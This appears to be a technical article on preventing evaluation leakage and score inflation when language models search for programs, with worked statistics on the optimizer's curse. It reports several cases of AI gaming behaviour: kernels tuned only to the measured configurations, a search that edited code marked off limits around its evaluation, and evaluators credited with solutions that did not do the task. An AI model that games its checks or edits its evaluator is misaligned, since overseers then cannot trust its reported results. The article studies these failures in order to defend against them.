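# Keeping held-out evaluation honest when language models search for programs

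## The search loop and the three jobs that evaluation data does

In a program search loop, a language model proposes programs, an evaluator scores them, and the scores shape the next proposals. Each proposed program, called a candidate, can be ordinary code, a prompt, or an agent scaffold, which is the code around a language model that decides when to call it, with what text and which tools. The evaluator is also code, and it runs a candidate on some data and returns a score. Since 2023 researchers have used such loops to find mathematical objects, schedule jobs in data centres, tune prompts and build machine learning models.

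A run may score hundreds or thousands of candidate programs, and its operators usually publish the score of the best one. Readers take that score as a forecast of how the program will do on new data. The forecast is fair only if the data used to compute the score had no part in producing or choosing the program, a condition that is easy to break in a search loop without noticing.

### One turn of the loop

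The current form of the method comes from Google DeepMind, where Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced a system called FunSearch. The user supplies an evaluation function and a starting program, which can be trivial. One turn then goes like this:

1. FunSearch samples two parent programs from its archive, favouring high scorers and short programs.
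2. It builds a prompt from them. The weaker program carries the label v0, the stronger one v1, and below them stands an empty header for v2.
3. The language model writes the body of v2.
4. The evaluator runs the new program on a set of inputs, under time and memory limits, and combines the scores on the separate inputs into one number, for example their mean.
5. The archive stores the program with its scores. Programs that crash, run out of time or return invalid output go in the bin.

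The next turn starts from the updated archive. FunSearch needed about a million samples from its model to reach its published results. It splits the archive into several separate populations, and every four hours it deletes the half whose best programs score lowest. The score therefore affects which programs become parents and which lines of descent survive, well before anyone chooses a final program.

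Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), also at Google DeepMind, scaled the idea up in *AlphaEvolve*. Their loop fits in six lines of code: sample a parent and some other programs as inspiration, build a prompt, ask the model for an edit, apply the edit, run the evaluator, and add the child to the database. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, whereas FunSearch evolves a single function of 10 to 20 lines. It also tolerates evaluations that last hours and needs only thousands of model samples. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, compared four of the open-source systems that followed (OpenEvolve, GEPA, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX). They found that all four use the same pattern of proposal, evaluation and feedback but differ in how they select programs and what context they give the model.

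Prompt optimisers run this loop on text. The optimiser in *GEPA* (2025) samples a parent from the prompts that score best on at least one instance, and a language model reflects on the parent's performance and rewrites it. *AdaGEPA* (2026), a variant that allocates feedback differently, describes the steps in more detail. The optimiser runs the parent on a small batch of examples, and the language model uses the outputs and scores to write a child prompt. If the child's average on the batch beats the parent's, the optimiser fully evaluates the child on a second data set and adds it to the pool. When the search ends, the optimiser returns the prompt with the highest average on that second set.

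Machine learning research agents run the search loop with whole experiments. In *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), the candidates are complete solutions to machine learning competitions on the site Kaggle. Whenever one of eight workers becomes free, a controller samples one or two parents by rank and hands them to an agent, which runs its own experiments and submits a revised solution. The controller scores the submission in a separate container and adds it to the population. *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models* (Kitharidis, Veenman and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller search, with four parents, twelve offspring per generation and a limit of 100 candidates. *Strategist* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) evolves agent scaffolds, five candidates at a time, and stores the reusable part of each one for later tasks.

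### Exact objectives and sampled ones

In some of these problems, reusing evaluation data does no harm because the score is itself the goal. FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points in an n-dimensional grid, with coordinates 0, 1 and 2, such that no three points lie on a line. *FunSearch* (Romera-Paredes, 2024) evaluates a set by checking whether it is a cap set and counting its points. In eight dimensions, the system found a cap set of 512 points, where the previous record was 496. Only four of 140 runs found one that large, but the failed runs don't weaken the result, because they don't change the set's validity or size and there is no unseen data on which it could do worse.

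AlphaEvolve's mathematical results are of the same kind. It found an arrangement of 593 spheres that touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions without overlapping, one more than the previous record, and a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49. For the matrix results, the evaluator rounds every entry to the nearest integer or half-integer so that the check is exact. The exemption applies only to the object found, not to claims about how often the search finds it. The claim that FunSearch finds the 512-point set in about 3% of runs is an estimate from 140 runs and could be wrong.

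FunSearch also evolved heuristics for online bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and each must go into a bin immediately. Here the score is an average over sampled instances, but the heuristic is useful only if it packs new items well. Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore evolved it on generated instances and, after the evolution was over, tested it on a standard benchmark. On the benchmark's smallest problems, it used 5.30% more bins than a theoretical lower bound, compared with 5.81% for best fit, the usual rule of putting each item in the fullest bin that still has room. The margin grew on larger problems.

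Novikov and colleagues faced the same question with more at stake when they evolved a rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. They used a simulator fed with historical workload snapshots, then tested the rule on unseen recent workloads and deployed it. After deployment, they found that it recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Measurements after deployment are about the strongest evidence of generalisation available. Their results for a rule that tunes a matrix multiplication routine are harder to interpret. They put half of the input shapes in a training set and half in an evaluation set, but the average speedup they published, 23%, covers all the routines, with no separate number for the evaluation half.

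Some tasks combine sampled and exact checks. When AlphaEvolve rewrote low-level code for the attention computation in language models, the evaluator compared each version with the original on random inputs. Passing that test was a sampled result, because a bug could affect only inputs that weren't tested. Human experts then confirmed that the final version is correct for all possible inputs, which made the correctness result exact.

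Programs can overfit when they are scored on a sample of tests. Pelleriti and colleagues took the best programs that four systems produced for programming contest problems and rescored them on the judges' private tests. For two of the systems, gains on the public tests did not carry over on at least 30% of the problems checked.

### Three jobs, one pile of data

A made-up example, loosely based on the data-centre case, helps to distinguish the roles. Suppose an operator wants to evolve a scheduling heuristic for a computing cluster and has 1,000 labelled instances. Each instance is a recorded workload that lists jobs and their processor and memory needs. Its label is the smallest number of machines that can hold the jobs, which a slow exact solver computed in advance. A heuristic passes an instance if it needs at most one machine more than the label. Its score is its accuracy, meaning the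 share of instances it passes. Assume also that the workloads are independent random draws from the kind of workload the cluster will see later.

The operator needs data for three different things.

**Guiding the design.** During the search, scores determine which heuristics become parents and what goes into the model's next prompt. The design set is the data whose scores or examples guide the search. Many loops keep one current version, the incumbent, and replace it when a new candidate scores higher. The instances used for that comparison also belong to the design set, because every later candidate builds on the result.

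**Choosing a winner.** The search produces several promising heuristics, and the operator chooses one to deploy. A selection set is data that the operator uses only for this choice, after the search has ended and the candidates no longer change.

**Estimating performance.** The operator also wants to know what accuracy to expect on next month's workloads. The published score estimates this accuracy and comes from the reporting set, which has influenced neither the search nor the choice.

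The same set can be used for two or all three of these jobs. This is tempting when labels are expensive, because the search could have learned from every instance reserved for reporting. For bin packing, the FunSearch team used a separate set for each job. They evolved heuristics on 20 generated instances of 120 items each, picked the best ones on 20 further instances of 250 items each, and took the published figures from the benchmark.

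A set can still serve as design data when the language model never sees its instances. *FunL2O* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a loop to evolve the code that turns optimisation problems into inputs for a neural network. The proposing model never sees a validation instance or its solution, but it does see the aggregate validation results of the best programs so far, and those results determine which programs enter the next prompt. The validation set is therefore a design set, although information about it reaches the program only through these scores.

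### The trouble with "validation"

Authors have no shared vocabulary for these roles. The table sorts the names in four recent papers by the job the data did.

| Paper | Guides the design | Picks the winner | Yields the published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | training set and validation set | hidden set, with a condition on the validation set | test set |
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues | D_train and D_search | D_val | D_test |
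| Kitharidis and colleagues | inner-validation set | inner-validation set | official test folds |
| Li and colleagues | validation set | validation set | test set |

Only Hambardzumyan and colleagues keep their validation data, D_val, out of the search. Lu and colleagues show the validation scores to the model that writes the next candidates, then use them again in the final selection. Among the candidates that beat the baseline on both the validation and hidden sets, they choose the one with the largest margin on the hidden set. Kitharidis and colleagues use one set both to guide the search and to choose the final candidate. They acknowledge that such a search is subject to overfitting, and they use the official test folds only after making that choice.

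"Validation" can also mean the reporting set. *VeRO* (2026), on agents that improve other agents, reports results on the public validation split of the GAIA benchmark, which has 87 instances. Other researchers do the same because GAIA's makers keep the official test answers private.

Even papers on the same algorithm can label the same kind of set differently. *GEPA* keeps a record of the best scores on "training" instances, while *AdaGEPA* calls the instances in the same step "validation" instances. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026), which applies GEPA to clinical text, also uses "validation", and there too scores on the set determine which prompts survive to become parents. The term "selection set" can be just as misleading. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), it means the data used to decide whether to accept each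 change while the loop is running, which makes it a design set in the sense defined above. The only reliable way to tell how a paper uses a set is to ignore the label and look for every decision that scores on the set affected.

### How far off an honest score can be

Even a perfectly clean reporting set gives only an estimate of accuracy. The true accuracy p of the operator's heuristic is the share of workloads it would pass if tested on every workload the cluster could ever see. The measured accuracy comes from only n of those workloads, and a different set of n would have given a somewhat different result. The difference between the measured accuracy and p is called sampling error, and the standard error is its typical size.

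For accuracy the formula is short. The score on one instance is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent instances divides the variance by n, and the square root brings it back to the scale of the score:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

In practice, the measured accuracy is used as an estimate of p. When the score on each instance is a quantity such as cost or running time, the standard error of the mean is the standard deviation of those scores divided by √n.

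Suppose the heuristic's true accuracy is 70%. The standard error of its measured score is 1.4 percentage points on all 1,000 instances, 3.2 on 200, and 4.6 on 100. Halving the standard error takes four times as many instances. About 95% of the time, the measured score falls within two standard errors of the true accuracy, which on 100 instances means within about 9 points.

These numbers are large compared with the gains that papers report. Lu and colleagues test on 200 questions per benchmark, which gives a standard error of 3.1 points at their average accuracy of about 74%. They treat two strategies as different in accuracy when the gap exceeds 2 points, so chance alone could easily turn a tie on a single benchmark into a win or a loss. Their average over 30 benchmarks (74.7% against 74.0% for the baseline) is therefore steadier evidence than the count of wins. *VeRO* also cites small samples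 as the reason for not dividing its 137 usable GAIA training instances three ways. A set of 40 would have a standard error of almost 8 points at 50% accuracy.

Comparing two heuristics on the same instances makes the measured difference less noisy, because instances that both pass or both fail cancel out. If two equally good heuristics disagree on 10% of instances, the difference measured on 200 shared instances has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. If each had 70% accuracy and was tested on a separate set of 200 instances, the standard error would be 4.6 points.

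This arithmetic assumes that the program was fixed independently of the n instances before the evaluator ran it on them. The assumption fails for a heuristic whose ancestors survived because they did well on those same instances. Some of their success was luck, and because the loop kept the lucky candidates, the estimate is biased upward by an amount that the standard error does not include.

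## How information about the evaluation data reaches the program

When a loop keeps a heuristic that was lucky on its evaluation data, it passes on information about that data. This is one form of leakage, which is any path by which information about evaluation data influences a program that the evaluator later scores on the same data. The table lists six common paths in search loops, roughly in order of how much information they carry. Researchers are an exception to this order and come last, because what a person passes on can range from a hunch to the answers.

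| Route | What passes | Who receives it | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | which candidates survive | the archive, then the next prompt | ranking on other data |
| Scores | a number per candidate, sometimes per instance | the proposing model | leaving scores out of the prompt |
| Failing cases | inputs, wrong outputs, expected answers | the proposing model | drawing cases only from the design set |
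| Logs and errors | anything a candidate prints or raises during evaluation | the proposing model | short messages in a fixed format |
| Files | labels or grading code | an agent that can read or edit files | running the evaluator where the agent has no access |
| Researchers | the reporting score | the people who plan the next run | a fixed plan, and new reporting data after a redesign |

Suppose the operator of the computing cluster uses 200 workloads as a design set. Reporting only whether a new heuristic beats the incumbent reveals at most one bit of information about them. An accuracy figure can take 201 values, so it reveals at most a little under eight bits. A list of passes and failures can reveal up to 200 bits, and a single failing workload, with its full list of jobs, can reveal more than that. Even one bit per comparison can add up, because a search may make thousands of comparisons.

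### Rankings and scores

Even when the model can't see the scores, the evaluation data can influence which program is returned if the search ranks programs by score. *Lineage Is Memory* (Yang and Shi, 2026) included a condition in which the model received no feedback, not even the score of the program it was revising. The loop still scored every proposal on the search data and returned the best one.

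Scoring less doesn't stop information about the evaluation data from reaching the program either. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) compares evaluation strategies on two question-answering benchmarks. Without evaluation feedback, the candidates stayed relatively weak and improved little. With scores on random parts of the search data, they came close to the quality reached with full evaluation. Partial scoring saves money, but it also means that a search can get most of the information it needs from a fraction of the scores.

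In most systems, the model receives scores. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) describes the usual feedback as mostly a program and its score. Some search loops give more detail. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three language models rewrite GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. After each round, the model received its kernel's speed and correctness on every measured configuration, such as a problem size or a set of parameters. The loop kept the new kernel only if its overall score improved. After the search, Gallego tested the final kernel on a configuration that the loop had not measured.

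In 53 searches, the final kernel beat the starting one by at least 5% on the measured configurations. Sixteen of those kernels gave wrong results or fell short of a 5% gain on a new configuration that the search had not measured. Gallego attributed two of the 16 failures to hardware limits that left no room for improvement, and the other 14 to kernels that suited only the measured configurations. One kernel ran 2.1 times as fast as the starting version on the measured configurations but about a third as fast as that version on the new one. The model's ten rounds of reasoning never mentioned the unmeasured case. Nobody had asked the model to game the benchmark, but the choice of which configurations to measure was enough to shape the code.

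The 30% failure rate is probably higher than it would be on an ordinary fresh sample. Gallego chose new configurations that differed in kind from the measured ones, so the rate reflects both overfitting and a change in the task.

### Failing cases and their answers

Many loops also show the model what went wrong. Yang and Shi compared six levels of such feedback on prompts and short programs. Each task had a search set of 16 to 36 examples and a separate held-out set. In six of the seven main tasks, the starting program lacked rules or label names that the model could learn from feedback. The accuracies below are averages over the seven tasks, from runs in which the model rewrote the original program in every round.

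| Feedback | What the model sees | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | the task and the original program, without a score | 51.5% |
| First failures | the score, a pass or fail for each example, and the first four failures with expected answers | 63.3% |
| Diverse failures | four failures that look different from one another, with expected answers | 69.4% |
| Random batch | four random examples, passed or failed, with expected answers | 68.6% |
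| Clustered failures | all failures in three to seven groups, with a sample wrong answer for each group | 67.1% |
| Clustered failures with answers | the same, with the input and the expected answer for each sample | 78.9% |

The main result is that parent inheritance, which lets each proposal edit the best candidate so far instead of the original, raised held-out accuracy by an average of 24 percentage points. Inheritance with only the first four failures shown scored 16 points higher than constant rewriting with clustered failures and answers shown.

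In another experiment, Yang and Shi counted how many answer labels from the feedback ended up in the finished program. The task was to sort bank customers' queries into 12 categories whose names appeared only in the feedback. The final prompts contained 5.6 of the 12 names on average and reached 37% held-out accuracy. Yang and Shi then added one sentence telling the model to copy task-specific facts from the feedback into the prompt. The average rose to 11.7 names, and accuracy to 86%. On a benchmark of translation errors, where the prompt already listed all the labels, the same sentence lowered accuracy by 6 points. Copying helped when the feedback contained facts that hold for every query and the prompt lacked them.

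Copying of this kind is legitimate on the design set because that set is meant to guide the search, not to forecast performance. If the operator shows the model a failing workload, the model may fix a general flaw in the heuristic, such as poor handling of memory-heavy jobs, or it may add a special case that fits only that workload. Testing on the reporting set will show which it did, provided that none of the set's workloads appeared in the feedback.

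If the failing workload came from the reporting set, the program could contain a solution specific to that workload, and the operator couldn't tell from the score whether it had learned a general rule. Failures from the selection set instead make it harder to choose between heuristics. A heuristic that the model wrote after seeing those failures has an advantage over one it wrote before, so the operator can no longer tell which is better on new workloads.

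### Logs, files and task descriptions

Logs can unintentionally reveal evaluation data, because a candidate program runs on that data and whatever it prints could describe it. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives its agents only the metrics that the task defines when an evaluation succeeds. When an evaluation fails, the agents receive only the type of error and its location in the program, plus a diagnostic message if the evaluator itself rejected the candidate. The system stores printed text and full error traces but withholds them from the agents. Yang and Shi return full error traces for their coding tasks, which is acceptable because the errors arise on the search set.

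A search can still get useful information when its logs are restricted. In *AgenticEvolve* the agents know how the evaluation instances were generated but can't see them, so they generate their own instances and experiment on those. These agents found better programs on average than otherwise identical agents that could not experiment, on both of the paper's heuristic design tasks and with all three language models. The advantage held on the hidden evaluation instances and on new ones. Peng and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that their access rules do not include an operating-system sandbox, which would isolate a candidate from the rest of the machine.

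Information about the evaluation data can reach the program directly if the agent can read the labels or the grading code. The labels should be hidden from the agent, and the agent must also be unable to change the code that surrounds the evaluation. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a long search to evolve rules for what to discard from the KV cache, the memory that a language model keeps of the text it has already read. Comments in the starting file marked part of the code as off limits, but the search software did not enforce them, and the search eventually changed that code. They recommend that the software reject any edit outside the permitted region.

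The task description can also reveal the evaluation data. In Gallego's benchmark, three descriptions mistakenly included the held-out configuration. Four winning kernels contained code written for the disclosed configurations, and all four passed the held-out test. When Gallego repeated the searches without the disclosure, none of the four cases recurred. For one model on one task, the kernel's speed on the held-out configuration fell from 2.31 times that of the starting version to 0.68 times. The overall pass rate hardly changed, so it would not have revealed the leak on its own.

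### Researchers who see the reporting score

Even if the software blocks every other route, people can still let information about the evaluation data influence the program. They may run a search several times and publish the run with the best test score, or look at the test score and redesign the search. In the first case, the language model receives no information from the reporting set, but people have still used that set to choose the result.

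*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for agents that carry out machine learning research, is a published example. Its October 2025 version gave each agent three independent rounds of up to 100 steps on each of eight tasks, then reported the best of the three results by the target metric on the test set. The published score therefore tends to be too high, and the rule favours agents whose results vary a lot.

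Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) dropped this rule in the May 2026 version of *FML-bench*. The agents see only validation metrics, and after 100 steps the benchmark's software picks the code with the best validation result and tests it once. The paper reports the mean of three rounds and records the gap between validation and test improvement. The old rule could matter a lot when results vary widely between rounds. For one agent on a continual learning task, the mean improvement was 0.349 on a normalised scale, with a spread of 0.339 across the three rounds.

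The benchmark's conclusion about diversity also changed. The 2025 paper found that agents with more diverse ideas tended to perform better, but the 2026 paper found no association between the diversity of solutions and performance. The change in selection rule may have contributed, but Zou and colleagues also changed the tasks, agents, language model and measure of diversity, so the cause is unclear.

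Redesigning a search in response to evaluation results is harder to spot than selecting programs by those results. Poudel and colleagues went through five versions of their search, making the main changes in response to results on RULER, a benchmark for long prompts, and then published their headline results on RULER too. One evaluation stage that they call "held-out" supplies three quarters of the fitness score that decides which programs survive, so its data is design data. The final rule still ranked first at high compression on a second language model and on longer prompts, neither of which the final search had used, so its gain is not confined to the design data. On LongBench-v2, a test of long-document comprehension, it scored 18.7%, while an older method scored 26.4%.

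Collecting new reporting data after each redesign would block this route. When that is impractical, researchers can at least disclose what they had seen. Yang and Shi registered their hypotheses before each batch of runs, and they report thinking of the copying instruction after inspecting logs from the same banking benchmark. A gain of 48 points is far too large to be explained by their having seen those logs, but a gain of two or three points would deserve suspicion.

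### When the evaluator itself is wrong

A score can also be too high because the evaluator gives credit for something that isn't a solution. Fresh data will expose leakage, which helps a program only on particular data, but it won't expose this fault, because the evaluator gives the same undeserved credit on any data it scores. Finding the fault takes independent re-execution, which means running the program again and checking by other means whether it did the task.

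Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, show how much such an audit can change results. They replayed 600 logged runs, covering five tasks and three search methods, to compare evolutionary search with independent sampling, in which the model writes many programs from the task description alone. On one scheduling task, a method appeared to score 5.06 times as high as independent sampling, but its winning program had not done the task. After the audit, the ratio was 1.02 at equal token use, and the method no longer appeared to beat the other two search methods.

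Three of the five evaluators accepted programs that failed the task. Search makes this fault worse, because the loop keeps whatever scores well and builds on it. In the worst run, more than a third of the candidates had the same undeserved score. Oved and colleagues applied the same checks to the evolved and the sampled programs, since auditing only one side would have biased the comparison. They re-executed a candidate only when it would have become the new best, so each run needed about six reruns instead of 200.

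Re-execution missed one fault because the rerun reproduced the same wrong result. Oved and colleagues found it only by comparing the data the program had submitted with the original problem, and correcting it cut one method's advantage from 8% to 5%. Because running the same code twice tests only whether the result is repeatable, an audit has to check the inputs and outputs against the task itself.

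Poudel and colleagues recommend checking each output before scoring it. Their evaluator checks that a program has returned the right number of items, without duplicates and within the permitted range. If a program breaks a rule, the evaluator records the output as invalid rather than low quality, so the program can't enter the archive with a meaningless score. They tightened these checks after two searches had reported 95.6 points, about the same as the model scores with no compression. A score that equals the theoretical ceiling is a good reason to inspect the program. With the faults repaired, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0 at a somewhat harsher level of compression.

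### What the model learned before the search

The problems above arise during or after the search. Pretraining contamination arises earlier, when the language model is trained on text that contains the benchmark's inputs, answers or published solutions. Splitting the benchmark later cannot remove it, because the model may have been trained on instances from all three sets.

The damage from memorization depends on the kind of candidate. If the candidate is a prompt or an agent scaffold, a language model also answers the test questions, so memorized answers raise the reporting score directly. A bin-packing heuristic is ordinary code that runs without the model. If the model memorized a good published method, that method will still pack new items well, and the score can be a fair forecast of its performance, but it is doubtful that the search discovered the method. For instance, Peng and colleagues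 use FunSearch's 2023 bin-packing heuristic as a reference, and the training data of the 2026 models in their experiments may well include descriptions of it.

The most direct remedy is to test on data newer than the model. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026) uses ten programming contests that the Japanese site AtCoder held between April and September 2026, after the published knowledge cutoff of Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models in the study. The researchers developed their search method on an older benchmark and froze it before using the new contests. Models with later cutoffs may have seen these contests, so the protection is temporary. Peng and colleagues tested their bin-packing programs on a public benchmark and on 100 newly generated sequences. The model cannot have seen the new sequences in training, but it may still reproduce methods it learned there.

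A run without feedback is a partial check for contamination, because it shows how well the model does without any information from the search. In Yang and Shi's no-feedback condition, accuracy was 90% on a public benchmark about negation, which could reflect memory, skill or both. It was 100% on a date-conversion task they had built themselves, where remembered test answers are an unlikely explanation. A high score without feedback therefore doesn't prove contamination, but that part of the result can't be attributed to the search.

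## Why the best of many scores is too high

Ranking candidates reveals less about the evaluation data than any other route, but it is enough to make a published score too high. If an operator measures several candidates fairly and publishes the best score, that score will, on average, overestimate the winner's true performance.

### Sixteen equally good heuristics

Suppose the operator of the computing cluster has 16 scheduling heuristics, each of which would pass exactly 70% of the workloads the cluster could ever see. The operator doesn't know they are equal, so he or she tests them on 100 workloads and keeps the one with the highest score. The standard error of each score is 4.6 percentage points, so chance alone will put some heuristics near 65% and others near 75%. The best score will almost certainly be above 70%, because it would fall short only if all 16 heuristics scored too low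 at once. If each does so half the time, the chance of that is one in 65,536.

The size of the error follows from writing each measured score as p + eZ. Here p is the true accuracy, e is the standard error, and Z is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because p is the same for every heuristic, the winner is simply the one with the largest Z:

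expected best score = p + e × κ

The factor κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, where K is the number of candidates. The second term is the inflation, meaning a program's score on the data used to choose it minus its score on fresh data.

| Candidates (K) | κ | Inflation on 100 instances | Inflation on 1,000 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.6 points | 0.8 points |
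| 4 | 1.03 | 4.7 points | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.1 points | 2.2 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 8.1 points | 2.6 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 11.5 points | 3.6 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 14.9 points | 4.7 points |

With 16 candidates and 100 instances, the operator should expect to publish a score of about 78% for a heuristic that will pass 70% of next month's workloads. This inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates, K. Going from 16 candidates to 1,000 less than doubles it, while cutting the data from 1,000 instances to 100 more than triples it. K must count every candidate that could have won. If the operator scores 1,000 heuristics and uses those scores to shortlist 16, K is 1,000.

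The table holds when the candidates are equally good, their errors are independent and roughly normal, and the data that scores them played no part in producing them. Program search breaks all of these conditions. Non-normal errors matter least. At 70% accuracy on 100 instances, the normal curve is a good approximation, though it makes the largest entries slightly too high. It works badly for very small sets, or for accuracies near 100%, where luck can raise a score only a little.

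Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect its true value to fall short of the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. The result doesn't require the candidates to be equally good or their errors to be normal or independent. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that compares the winner with the truly best candidate. The winner's measured score is at least as high, because it won, and its true score is no higher. Measured score minus true score is therefore at least as large for the winner as for the truly best candidate, for which it averages zero because the estimate is unbiased.

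*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the winner's curse when it arises from searching for prompts or programs on benchmark data. The paper compares the winner's score with how well the whole search procedure would perform on fresh data, averaged over repeated runs. A claim about a search method needs that comparison, but an operator who wants to deploy one heuristic needs to know only its accuracy on fresh workloads.

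### When some candidates really are better

Real differences between the options reduce the inflation, because part of the winner's lead is then real. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to that paper gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. The inflation is 0.85 standard errors when the true values are equal, 0.54 when neighbouring values are one standard error apart, and 0.21 when they are two apart. At a spacing of one standard error, the best option gets the highest score 73% of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, so it greatly overstates how much modest differences reduce the inflation.

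In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang adapt this reasoning to search loops. In their selection model, the true effects of a round's candidates follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and measurement adds an error to each. Leaving aside errors that candidates share, the share of a candidate's measured lead that is real, on average, is the reliability ratio:

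reliability = s² / (s² + e²)

Suppose the true accuracies of the 16 heuristics vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the standard error is 4.58 points, as it is on 100 instances. The variances of independent sources add, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(2² + 4.58²), or 5.0 points. The winner therefore appears 1.77 × 5.0 = 8.8 points better than the average candidate. The reliability ratio is 4/25, or 0.16, so the winner's true advantage is 1.4 points, and the other 7.4 points are luck.

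On 1,000 instances, the same group of heuristics would have a reliability ratio of 0.66. The winner would appear 4.4 points better than average and really be 2.9 points better. More data thus lowers the winning score but leads to a better winner. Adding more candidates mostly inflates the winning score. With 100 heuristics and 100 instances, the winner would appear 12.5 points better than average but really be 2.0 points better. Picking the top scorer is still the best choice in this model, but it is a mistake to publish its score as a forecast.

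If the operator knew s, they could correct the winner's measured lead by multiplying it by the reliability ratio. Smith and Winkler propose a similar Bayesian correction that combines each estimate with prior knowledge about how much the options differ. Ben-Haim asks where the required probability distributions are supposed to come from. A search loop can estimate s from its own scores, but the estimate is poor in a short run with little data.

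The normal distribution is also a doubtful description of what language models propose. Hu and Tang scored every candidate of some loops on 600 extra instances and found that a few rewrites were catastrophically bad. Such failures increase s but don't help the operator choose between two good programs, so the formula makes the scores look more reliable than they are. Even so, across nine combinations of task, model and software, the predicted ratio of true to measured lead was off by only 0.064 on average, and by 0.034 when Hu and Tang replaced the normal curve with the effects they had observed.

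### Errors that candidates share

The operator tests every heuristic on the same 100 workloads. If those workloads happen to be easy, all the scores are too high, but this shared error doesn't affect which heuristic scores best. A heuristic can come out best by luck only because of error that differs between heuristics.

Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with even odds. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75% of the time and exceeds the truth by half the fixed amount on average. If the two errors are always the same, the chosen estimate is equally often too high and too low, so the bias disappears.

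The inflation can be large even for similar programs. Suppose any two of the 16 equally good heuristics disagree on only 10% of workloads. On 100 workloads, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 3.2 points, so each heuristic has an individual error of 2.2 points. The expected inflation is 1.77 × 2.2, or about 4 points, half the figure for independent errors. The error that the heuristics share still makes the winning score uncertain, but does not raise it on average.

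In practice, programs share errors. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Candidates in a search loop often descend from one parent, so they may agree even more. A loop that seeks diverse candidates loses some of the protection that shared errors provide, but gains a larger s.

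Search loops also have a source of shared error that a simple contest lacks, because they usually judge a candidate by its measured gain, which is its score minus the incumbent's. If the incumbent's score was too low by chance, every candidate's gain looks too large. In Hu and Tang's runs, 40% to 56% of the error variance in a measured gain was common to all the candidates in a round. On fresh data, this error averages zero before selection, but not among the changes the loop accepts.

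### What acceptance does to the error

Many search loops use greedy acceptance, keeping a change whenever it scores higher than the current program. The overstatement is the gain measured on the data used to choose the change, minus the gain on fresh data. Greedy acceptance produces overstatement even with one candidate per round, because a change is more likely to be kept when its measured score is high by chance.

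The table works this out for one candidate tested on fresh data. Here e is the standard error of the measured gain.

| True change | Chance of acceptance | Average reported gain if accepted | Average overstatement if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| +e | 84% | 1.29e | 0.29e |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80e | 0.80e |
| −e | 16% | 0.53e | 1.53e |
| −2e | 2% | 0.37e | 2.37e |

If e is 3 points, a change that lowers true accuracy by 3 points has a 16% chance of acceptance. When the loop accepts such a change, the logged gain averages 1.6 points, which overstates the true effect by 4.6 points. A harmful change passes only if noise in the measurement raises its score by more than the harm lowers it, so the worst accepted changes have the largest errors on average.

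The share of accepted changes that are harmful and the average overstatement therefore depend on the mix of proposals. If nine in ten proposals lower accuracy by e and the rest raise it by e, 63% of accepted changes are harmful and the average overstatement is 1.07e. If the proportions are reversed, only 2% are harmful and the average overstatement is 0.31e. The first mix is probably closer to practice once a search has made its easy gains. In Hu and Tang's loops, only 4% to 39% of the proposals made after the first rewrite of a crude prompt improved on the incumbent.

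### Fixed questions and adaptive ones

So far, the candidates have not depended on the data used to score them. In a search loop they do, because the loop repeatedly queries the same data set, requesting one program's score each time, and earlier scores influence later queries. This is called adaptive reuse.

If someone fixes all k programs before opening the data, a standard bound limits the error of every score at once. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, state it for n independent instances and scores between 0 and 1. The probability that any of the k scores misses its true value by more than ε is at most

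2k × exp(−2ε²n)

The exponential bounds the chance of a large miss for one program, and multiplying it by k bounds the chance of a large miss for any of the k programs. Solving for ε gives an error that grows like √(log k / n). With 1,000 instances and 1,000 programs, all the scores are within 7.3 points of the truth with at least 95% probability. With a million programs, the margin is 9.4 points. A clean data set can therefore give accurate scores for a very large number of programs if they are fixed in advance.

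Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, pointed out that classical theory assumes analyses are planned in advance, whereas real analysts choose new ones after seeing earlier results. The error can then reach roughly √(k/n) for k queries on n samples, so a hundredfold increase in queries can make it ten times as large.

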